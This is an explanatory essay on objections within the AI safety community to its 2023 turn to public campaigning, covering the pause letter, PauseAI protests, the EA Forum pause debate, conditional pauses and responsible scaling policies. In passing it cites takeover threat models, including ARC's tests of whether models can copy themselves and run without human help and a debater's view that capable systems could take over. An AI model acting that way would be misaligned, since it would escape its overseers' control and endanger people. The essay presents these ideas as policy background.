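# Objections inside the AI safety community to its 2023 turn to public advocacy

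## How AI safety groups turned to public campaigning in 2023

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in the field worry most that advanced AI could kill most of humanity or permanently take control from it. Until 2023 they mostly avoided public campaigning and rarely spoke to legislators. They did technical research, took jobs at AI companies and wrote policy papers. Between March and November of that year, they published open letters, picketed company offices, set up a lobbying group in Washington and put up billboards in London. Some of their own researchers and funders thought this was a mistake. Most people on both sides took the danger seriously but disagreed about whether raising a public alarm would reduce it.

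### A small community with one large funder

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisers whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Many joined through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, or LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning whose members have long discussed AI.

The AI safety community was small. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that "a few thousand" people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, meaning that they put humanity's long-run future first among causes. He based the guess on a count of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% named the long-term future as their top cause. The number is only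 a rough guide to the size of the AI safety community, because many longtermists work on other things and some safety researchers are not longtermists.

AI safety groups got much of their money from Open Philanthropy. According to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. Its grants went to the Center for AI Safety and, in part, to the Future of Life Institute, the two groups behind the year's best-known public statements. People who campaigned and people who doubted campaigning often had the same funder.

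### Why the community had kept quiet

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained why the AI safety movement did not try to slow AI down, and Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) summarised the reasons before arguing against them. One was the fear that pressure from safety advocates would most affect American companies, especially those careful enough to listen, so the lead in the AI race would pass to more reckless developers or to other countries. A worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach. Campaigning for slower progress seemed a betrayal of AI developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda inside their companies. Alexander also worried that an open fight with the field might teach AI researchers, most of whom were neutral or friendly towards safety work, to see its advocates as a hostile faction.

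Grace thought the community had dismissed the idea of slowing AI development too quickly. She described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject and a double standard: people who were willing to try designing a benevolent superintelligence regarded slowing anyone down as hopeless. Her essay appeared in December 2022, three months before GPT-4, and she reported that people she argued with had been moving towards her view. Some of the thinking behind the 2023 turn was therefore already in place, though few people had acted on it.

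People feared locking in bad rules early partly because they did not know what to ask for. Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that, after hundreds of hours of discussion, he and other veterans of the field agreed on very little. They did not agree on which policy goals would do more good than harm, or on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. This gave them poor grounds for lobbying for particular laws. On his view, staying quiet was also a deliberate plan that assumed there was time. He advised people to build credibility over many years and save it for an "AI crunch time", which he thought most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century.

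Akash Wasil, who worked at the Center for AI Safety in the spring of 2023 and writes on LessWrong as Orpheus, later recalled that before GPT-4 many people in AI governance also expected to seem crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction. He was unsure how true this had ever been. In May and June 2023 he held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, which he described in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with the forum user hath. He had half expected the staffers to scoff, but found them curious and often eager for someone to explain the basics. He acknowledged that staffers are polite to visitors as part of the job. He also tended to include loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers, so his meetings were only a weak test of how officials would respond to a message focused on those risks.

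Wasil's trip also raised the worry that one person's rash move could damage the AI safety community's reputation and make officials less willing to meet others. Before going, Wasil consulted between ten and twenty people in AI governance. Most found the idea important but confusing, several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent figure explicitly told him not to do it. He granted that fears about politically inept newcomers were reasonable, but still found the prevailing culture "overly protectionistic toward new efforts".

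Members of the community distinguish the "inside game", which is seeking influence through private advice, research and jobs inside companies or governments, from the "outside game", which is applying public pressure through means such as open letters, protests and media campaigns. Before 2023 the community relied almost entirely on the inside game, though perhaps less actively than outsiders imagined. Most of the governance people Wasil asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and he wrote of the supposed quiet work in Washington, "I don't think anyone has the ball."

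### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

After OpenAI released the language models GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, many people in the AI safety community came to expect dangerous AI much sooner. By October, Thomas Larsen (2023), the head of a new lobbying group, was warning a federal advisory committee about the next three to ten years.

The first big public move was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and independent experts would use the halt to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. The proposal was close to what participants in the later debate called an unconditional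 pause, a halt on training AI systems above a fixed size regardless of test results. The rival idea was a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show that a system has reached a stated level of danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which TIME published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Within days, a Fox News reporter asked at a White House briefing what the president was doing about the risk.

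Campaigners hoped that this kind of attention would widen the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without seeming extreme. Wasil came back from Congress convinced that the window was already very wide, because few members had settled views on AI. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had been trying to do AI policy work in Washington since 2018, disagreed, arguing that military interest in AI would narrow what Congress could consider.

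Funders were also moving towards policy advocacy, though more quietly. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his remark two years earlier about how hard it was to know what to ask for. "Much has changed since then," he wrote, and listed twelve policies he now tentatively favoured, including licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of high-end chips and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares.

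In the same discussion under Wasil's dialogue, one commenter attributed the change to research done in the intervening years. Another thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject respectable, so that officials suddenly wanted suggestions. Wasil leaned toward the second explanation, seeing people share old ideas more than come up with new ones. That explanation seems likelier, given that Muehlhauser said none of his twelve ideas had been scrutinized enough or, as far as he knew, worked out in enough detail to use immediately. If so, officials wanted suggestions before the field had finished deciding what to recommend.

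Street protests began in May 2023. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that month, according to the group's *About Us*, which describes a protest at Microsoft's Brussels office as its first public action. PauseAI's list of protests starts earlier, with protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. In Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) asked governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until society was "sufficiently prepared".

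A week later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a much milder statement with far more prominent signatories. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for no particular policy. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it easier. Wasil, who had helped to draft the sentence, later said he had expected little from it ("meh, what is an open letter going to do?") but had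 come to consider it more than a hundred times as useful as many other things he did.

Having company heads on the list made it hard to dismiss the subject as a crank's obsession, but it also raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should restrain. Inside the movement, Alexander had already wondered in 2022 about rules that would let only a few big companies research the most advanced AI, slowly and carefully. He said he would hate such rules but would accept them if nothing else worked.

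Congressional staffers had often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation. In August the Center for AI Policy, a new organisation led by Larsen, offered to supply it. The center asked Congress for a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced AI systems and hold emergency powers to shut down development. It also proposed making developers strictly liable for extreme harms, meaning liable without proof of negligence. The founders, who started with a grant from Lightspeed Grants and private donations, said they would tell policymakers openly that concern about extinction was their reason. They contrasted themselves with organisations that built up influence to use later.

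The last campaign of the year had a narrower target, the responsible scaling policies (RSPs) that the leading AI companies favoured by autumn. Under an RSP, a company publicly commits to add safeguards or stop when its models reach stated capabilities. Activists formed Control AI in October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and asked the governments attending not to endorse RSPs, which the activists regarded as permission to keep scaling. In *Taking control*, published the same month, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called for a global cap on computing power for AI and a multinational consortium to oversee the most advanced work. Wasil had by then joined Control AI, half a year after a senior colleague told him to stay away from Congress.

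Other groups also campaigned around the summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported an international PauseAI protest on 21 October, a small billboard campaign in London and plans for a protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI later claimed credit for the absence of scaling policies from the summit's communiqué, though diplomats may have had other reasons for leaving them out.

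### The AI Pause Debate

A debate series on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, put in writing much of the community's dissent that would otherwise have stayed in private conversation. Ben West announced the series on 8 September 2023 with the question "should we push for a pause on the development of AI?" The organisers invited eleven people, who took part as individuals. The first three posts appeared on 16 September, and others followed at about one a day. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* records the series.

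The first three contributions showed the range of views. David Manheim of the research group ALTER described how a pause might work, Larsen proposed policies, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Later contributors included Matthew Barnett of the forecasting group Epoch AI, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, who recommended conditional pauses. Two of those invited, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and an anonymous professor, are not among the authors. Alexander published a summary on 10 October.

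Most contributors discussed whether a pause would be good. Holly Elmore, who supported a pause, discussed whether to appeal to the public for one. Her post received 263 points, the most of any in the collection, while Belrose's drew the most comments, 167. Forum points are a poor measure of agreement, since readers also reward effort and clarity, but readers were evidently willing to hear the case for appealing to the public.

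### The objections

Several of the objections were in circulation within days of the pause letter, well before anyone wrote them up at length.

- Public pressure would make AI safety a partisan cause. In *Widening Overton Window*, a LessWrong thread from the days after the letter, one commenter already feared "tribal warfare" between people who wanted AI slower and people who wanted it faster.
- Opponents would accuse the campaigners of regulatory capture, because licences and similar burdens can shield large companies from small rivals.
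- Legislators in a hurry would pass bad laws, or, as another commenter in that thread put it, "absolutely useless legislation", and then lose interest.
- A pause could itself raise the risk. One route is an overhang, meaning unused computing power or know-how that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends.
- Extreme demands would cost the community its credibility, and so would warnings that came years too early. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on the EA Forum raised both worries at the time, the second by way of the boy who cried wolf.
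- Machine-learning researchers and AI companies would come to see safety people as adversaries, and would stop working with them.

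## The case for campaigning in public without delay

Campaigners for a pause saw some value in the safety community's quiet work but thought it used only half of the methods open to a movement. Holly Elmore set out this view most fully in her contribution to the AI Pause Debate in September 2023. She had trained as an evolutionary biologist and had been around animal advocacy all her life. She started working on AI safety only when a pause became a live proposal, and began organising protests for one in the San Francisco area.

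### How outside pressure could help insiders

Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. The Humane League, a charity that persuades food companies to treat animals better, both negotiates with those companies and protests against them. More radical groups work alongside it, such as Direct Action Everywhere, which might break into a factory farm at night and film what it finds. A company that fears exposure has a reason to sign a voluntary commitment. AI companies in 2023 had much less reason to do so. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would refuse it access. Elmore argued that with enough public anger, the companies might beg ARC to inspect them. Voters' support would also help politicians stand up to the industry's lobbyists.

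Elmore attributed the neglect of public campaigning to historical accident and temperament. She argued that before ChatGPT, most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so only work from the inside had any chance, and the field attracted technical people who preferred that kind of work. By August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction from AI and 82% wanted AI development to go slowly. Elmore concluded that public disbelief was no longer a reason to avoid campaigning.

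The polls measured agreement, which is easier to give than commitment, and nobody yet knew what people would give up for a pause. In *Go Mobilize*, his 2023 study of protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, Charlie Harrison cited a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans called AI the most important political issue. He added that Medicare scored no higher, so the figure does not prove that people were indifferent to AI.

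Elmore also thought safety staff at AI companies confused the public. Most people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it. They may decide the fear is insincere, or that the talk of danger is a bid for regulatory capture. She worried about the staff too, because people who depend on a company for a salary or access to its models tend to adopt its view of what is reasonable.

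### Why "pause", and why at once

Elmore wanted a global halt to the development of the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. Developers would have to prove their systems safe, whereas at the time critics had to prove them dangerous. She defended the word "pause" mainly as a message that does little harm when people misunderstand it. Someone who half understands "pause AI" will still want to slow it down, while someone who half understands "align AI" may end up supporting work that makes AI more powerful. She argued that working out the exact terms of a law was not the campaigners' job, because legislators would rewrite them anyway. Others in the debate disputed both the slogan and the policy.

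Elmore disagreed with people who told her that campaigning should wait because a pause would be most useful just short of superintelligence, when researchers could study the systems that most resembled it. She replied that nobody knows where that line is or how long it would take to win a pause, and that a pause so close to the line would leave no margin if someone broke the rules. She also argued that while advocates stayed silent, companies would give the public their own account of AI, and people would come to rely on the technology and be less willing to stop.

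She conceded two serious dangers. An overhang could make the first big training run after a pause unpredictable, perhaps enough to make pausing the greater risk. She mentioned a limit on computing power that rises on a schedule as a remedy. The other danger was partisanship. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents then starting to identify with speeding AI up. She answered that AI would become political whatever the safety community did, and that a broad coalition would be harder to pigeonhole. This is the weakest part of her case, because even if partisanship was coming anyway, campaigners could still bring it on sooner or make it worse.

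### What a protest can convey

Many in the community disliked protests because a placard has no room for qualifications. In October 2023 the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Both had attended a protest at Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September. Miles's sign read "Careful Now", partly because he could think of little else he fully endorsed that would fit.

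Miles came to accept that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he still doubted that campaigning for a pause would help, because political actions so often have the opposite of their intended effect. He felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. Elmore answered that audiences take in a message more general than the policy, namely that AI is dangerous and that there is a remedy they can support. She knew a fellow organiser who was unsure that a pause was good but more confident that campaigning for one was.

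Elmore said that anyone who sees a protest understands immediately that the protesters find something unacceptable, while a blog post weighing pros and cons may never convey that. People also tend to assume that anyone who knew of a world-ending danger would be protesting, and she had found it hard to understand why AI safety researchers were not.

At the Meta protest, she had demanded that the company stop releasing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy once they are public. She thought this was clear, but some people found it too technical and others disliked the activist tone. Someone on Twitter took her to mean that foreign companies could not build such powerful models themselves, and implied that she was racist. She came away more attached to "pause", though one misread protest is weak evidence for any slogan.

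Miles's deeper worry was that campaigners who simplify in order to persuade may come to believe the simple version. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room and politics to mud wrestling, and did not trust himself to do both. Elmore thought that people could switch between the two. She said that protesting had been lonely and that other members of the community had made it harder, so it had not been a slide into something easy and pleasant. When she named fear for job prospects as the main obstacle to advocacy, the reply was that this sounded like "straightforward cowardice". By the end, Miles was inclined to think that rationalists' reluctance to take advocacy seriously was a failure of rationality, and he wanted somebody other than himself to do the work.

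Joseph Miller, who now leads PauseAI UK, treated uncertainty as a reason to act. In the spring of 2024, he put the chance that OpenAI's next model would cause extinction at about one in 10,000, roughly the level he would accept for each new model. He was more worried about the models after that, and few alignment researchers expected to have a reliable technical solution in time. He saw protest as a fallback that required no new ideas or permission. He argued that because the public reacts late to exponential change, a small movement had to exist before people suddenly realized that AI threatened their jobs. His model was the American sugar lobby, which had flooded a congressman with phone calls for five weeks after he made a careless joke to one of its lobbyists.

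A reader objected that support for a movement is hard to take back, because movements gather momentum and their founders may lose control of them, as when environmentalists turned against nuclear power. Miller replied that the course AI was already on was even riskier. It is still unclear whether the movement will grow as he bet it would. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) records that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. But the largest AI safety protest PauseAI cited in its 2026 fundraising appeal drew 300 people. If attendance keeps doubling at that rate, protests will reach 30,000 people in nearly four years.

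### The argument from honesty

Elmore wrote that withholding warnings from the public felt wrong to her. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe went further in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, posted in October 2023. They said they kept meeting people who believed that it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI, but that this could not happen. These people supported something feasible instead, and did not say that stopping would be best because they would lose credibility. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even when every spoken sentence is true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief.

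They also had a practical complaint. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community thought AI companies could safely continue. They blamed this impression on researchers who praised responsible scaling policies loudly but said only in private that a saner world would stop. Each silence, they argued, made it harder for the next person to speak. They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that all such AI work should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. They admitted that people who spoke up would suffer personally at first, but believed that a community that was honest together would delay dangerous AI far longer than any scaling policy could.

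The post had a score of minus five on the EA Forum. In the most popular comment, a reader objected that hiding an opinion is not what people usually mean by lying, and that backing a second-best policy is not deceitful, since someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15. Another reader, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement would have got far if held to the post's standard. A third asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies believed the statement that Leahy and Gabe wanted them to sign. If they did not, the proposed norm would lead others to suspect them of dishonesty when they merely disagreed.

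One commenter disliked the tone but understood why the authors were suspicious. At a Senate hearing that May, a senator reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman kept to that subject in his answer. When pressed for his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction.

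Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano of ARC, whose work on scaling policies they thought companies were using as cover. He published his views on the same forum the same day. He wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including limits on making some hardware, could reduce the risk significantly, but that governments did not agree on the goal. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone might do little good or even cause harm, because chips would pile up and development would move to laxer countries. So he did hold something close to the belief they suspected, and an official who knew him only as a supporter of scaling policies would have learned something from it. But his reasons for not campaigning on it went well beyond protecting his influence.

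### What congressional staff made of the warning

Wasil's meetings in Congress offer some evidence on whether candour reduces influence. As he recounted in the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. Most of those he met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who hold middle and lower ranks in a congressional office. In about one in ten offices, staff said their member was keen to introduce a bill or to be central to someone else's. Some staff sent him work in progress, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in all.

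Some staffers told Wasil that they already worried about AI like Skynet, the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. But they were usually glad that someone else was working on the problem and had no plans to do so themselves. He counted about four people who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. The trip suggested that indifference was a bigger obstacle than mockery, since a staffer could accept that AI might end the world and still have many other priorities. It could not show how staff would have reacted to a blunter warning.

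Wasil said that if he did it again he would emphasize loss of control more. He said the community's culture had discouraged him and his peers from telling officials what they really thought, rather than what would be well received. He also granted that some people in Washington would lose standing if they were fully direct. In a later review of the dialogue, he noted that officials had come to accept that AI mattered for national security. He thought they now needed to hear why AI systems that pursue unintended goals make it unwise to treat AI as just another technology in which America must lead.

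### The radical flank argument

Elmore hoped for what scholars of social movements call the radical flank effect. A movement's most extreme members can make its moderates look reasonable by contrast, or discredit them by association. Elmore expected that if some people demanded a halt, licensing and safety testing would look like the middle ground.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group, whose aims and methods varied, and then about a moderate group, described to everyone in the same words. In the animal-rights experiment, the first group wanted either better farms or an end to all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked offices, doused delivery trucks in blood and in some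 cases advocated violence. Radical methods raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal-rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both rises are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have made them more likely to contrast the two.

In the animal-rights experiment, radical aims alone did not significantly increase support for the moderates, although participants did identify with the moderates somewhat more. Most AI protesters combine a radical aim with lawful methods. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported in late 2025 that PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. On this evidence, these protesters should expect little of the benefit Elmore described.

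Breaking the law would be risky. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment on 8,001 French citizens, found that blocking transport or damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not benefit moderate groups. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protest turned people against the activists but not against the wider cause. The French study deserves more weight because its sample is more than ten times the size of the other two combined, though none of these experiments was about AI.

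Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that radicals can raise the profile of an issue for everyone or tarnish the whole movement, especially if they turn violent. Her example of success was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the blockades and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a national issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes.

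### Protests against other technologies

Campaigners also had to answer the view that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases in which protest had helped to do so. Under *Efficacy of AI Activism* he explained to confused readers that each of his figures was a range for the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. His main estimates were these:

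| Outcome | Difference made by protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's shift towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
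| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are Harrison's own guesses after a few hours on each case, and he disclosed that he had joined AI protests. He also picked cases in which protest might have mattered, so his list can't be used to estimate how often protest fails. The low figures for treaties matter most here because a global pause would need an international agreement. Harrison was encouraged that protest had shaped such agreements at all, but he put its contribution at no more than 15 points.

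Kazakhstan's nuclear history fits Elmore's claim that outsiders and insiders need each other. In 1989 a mass movement led by a poet forced the authorities to cancel 11 of 18 planned nuclear tests. Later, American and Soviet experts who wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons persuaded two US senators to set up a programme that helped pay for removing the country's arsenal. Harrison thought the experts had benefited from the public mood.

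Harrison studied GM crops far more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveying six historians. In the mid-1980s the European public hardly knew what the technology was. In March 1996 mad cow disease broke into the news and the first GM crops arrived, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly. None of this showed that GM food was harmful, but campaigners were ready and press coverage turned hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries passed their own bans, supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and in June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new crops. The protests were often small, which encouraged him about PauseAI.

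Some of the conditions were missing for AI. Green parties sat in several European governments, but Harrison found no governing party that wanted an AI pause. He thought this outweighed every reason for optimism about winning a pause soon, though he expected protest to make milder rules easier to pass. One of his reasons for optimism has since weakened. In 2023 he judged that AI companies were probably not outspending the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, which had spent over $140 million in the United States in about five years. By August 2025, a single network of pro-AI political groups had raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

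Harrison also advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities of doom and more about injustice, such as a few executives gambling with everyone's lives. A later trial supports the first half of that advice. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

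Harrison's best example of a small movement stopping a powerful industry was the protest against GM crops in Europe. A reader of *Go Mobilize* pointed out that most plant scientists regard Europe's restrictions on these crops as a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated them, so by his own account the protesters had been wrong about the danger.

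## The case for quiet persuasion and conditional rules

Some people who wanted binding limits on AI still feared that a mass campaign would lead to misguided laws, as the one against GM crops had. The anonymous lab researcher in the AI Pause Debate gave the fullest statement of this position. The researcher was fairly confident that a conditional pause was a better goal than an unconditional one, and argued, with less confidence, that stirring up public pressure for a pause would be bad.

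### Five goals, from full speed to a permanent ban

The researcher first set aside what was politically possible and asked how good each of five goals would be if its supporters achieved it.

| Goal | What would happen | The researcher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Labs race to human-level AI, test for safety only where that costs no time, and publish their models | Drastically raises the risk of catastrophe |
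| Iterative deployment | Developers release systems, watch for harm and fix it, withdrawing a system if necessary | Better, because people notice some problems while they are still small |
| Conditional pause | The law stops development when tests show a set level of danger, until the developer shows that the harm will not follow | Much better than iterative deployment |
| Temporary unconditional pause | The law bans models above a fixed size, such as anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Clearly worse than a conditional pause, and perhaps no better than iterative deployment |
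| Permanent ban | All progress towards human-level AI stops, including work on algorithms and chips | Tentatively the best of the five, but unrealistic |

The researcher opposed pause campaigns but ranked a permanent ban first, reasoning that a world able to agree on one could probably solve many other problems too, and could get many of AI's benefits later by other means. They would also have accepted a ban with an exception for one closely watched government project. They did not want a ban that left research and chip-making free and relied on extreme surveillance to stop people from using the results.

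A conditional pause needs a test to trigger it. The researcher suggested using ARC's tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A company might have to stop when its model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability. In *Pause For Thought*, a post summarizing the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed this proposal alongside the "surgical pause", in which leading labs preserve their lead over rivals and use it for safety work when that will help most.

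### A limit that has to keep falling

An unconditional pause needs a legal limit on the size of training runs, which legislators would probably express in computing operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The researcher supposed that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world would fall by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.16, every year. A limit that starts at L would therefore have to fall to L × 10^(−t/2) after t years.

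Suppose, purely for illustration, that legislators set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, exactly where the danger begins, and that a run of this size costs $100 million. If the price of computing does not change, the limit has to fall like this:

| Years after the law | Largest legal run, in operations | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | $32 million |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | $10 million |
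| 3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | $3.2 million |
| 4 | 10²³ | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²² | $320,000 |

By the fifth year the limit would be 316 times lower, so a law that at first restrained a handful of rich companies would also reach start-ups and university departments. If legislators left the limit unchanged, a developer could by then legally use 316 times as much computing as a catastrophe requires. The researcher expected such a pause to end either when some other kind of regulation replaced it or when the limit got so low that somebody broke the law and built the dangerous system.

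Governments could slow this process by also banning research on algorithms and better chips. The researcher made this point in reply to Matthew Barnett, who had argued in the debate that an indefinite pause would need a global police state. But a ban on research would go much further than a halt to large training runs.

Better algorithms would undermine a conditional pause as well, because people can improve a model after it has passed its tests. When a reader raised this, the researcher proposed that regulators keep testing the strongest models after the pause begins and tighten the rules if necessary. Regulators could also withdraw a released model if users found ways to push it past the threshold. For this to work, companies would have to stop publishing model weights, since nobody can recall them once they are public.

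### Why wait for a trigger

A later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, which the researcher thought would greatly help many kinds of alignment research. They also guessed, with much uncertainty, that waiting would make the pause longer. As models improve, the evidence of danger will probably become clearer, and more people will probably want to stop. Meanwhile, society would learn how people misuse AI by seeing it happen.

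The researcher also thought a conditional rule would be easier to pass. Most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. An unconditional pause is simpler to explain, which the researcher considered a big advantage in a public campaign that gets "about five words". It is also harder to game and less likely to come too late. But the researcher expected the leading companies to care enough about safety not to cheat in the short term, and thought regulators could reduce the risk of acting too late by setting the threshold low.

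David Manheim, who had proposed a pause starting in about two years, replied that governments were already behind schedule. Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, he wrote, and nuclear arms talks between just two countries take years to start and another three or four to finish. The researcher agreed about the urgency and wanted to push for a conditional pause at once. The two disagreed about what to do until a testing regime existed. Manheim did not believe anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk, so he wanted a ban on very large models in the meantime. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is a criterion too, and asked why people insisted on a blanket ban when a conditional one would get far more support.

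They also disagreed about how much warning tests could give. The researcher thought it much easier to tell whether people could misuse a system than whether the system itself had dangerous aims, and expected misuse to become a serious threat first. Manheim thought any general system powerful enough for catastrophic misuse would also be powerful enough to take over. If he is right, a pause that starts when tests find a risk of misuse may come too late to prevent a takeover.

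### Responsible scaling policies as a compromise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, spent months of 2023 helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). People kept asking whether he supported a pause, and he answered in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI if developers soon built sufficiently advanced systems on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on more capable general models, the chips that train them and the algorithms that improve them. The pause might last for decades, with small steps forward in between.

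Since most people did not share his views, he feared a campaign would win only a partial pause. Like Christiano, he worried that researchers would move to countries without a ban and that an overhang would build up. A badly enforced rule might restrain only conscientious developers and leave AI development to everyone else.

Karnofsky gave two examples, with little confidence in either. He would consider a pause bad if it rested on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn. It would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because it would show the world that America took the danger seriously. The second example supports the campaigners' case, since they were trying to create broad public support. Karnofsky thought that at least someone should try advocacy, if only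 to learn how far the public could be mobilized.

He preferred RSPs because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. Someone who finds a catastrophe far-fetched can still agree to stop if a test points to one. He also thought good regulation would be very hard to design, so he wanted companies to try out rules that governments could later tighten. He wrote that RSPs alone were not enough and that the law should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

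Wasil thought the existing policies were too vague. He complained that Anthropic's did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Another commenter called this complaint lazy and quoted the policy's thresholds. A third thought only one of the quoted passages was specific and found nothing in them about how long a pause would last.

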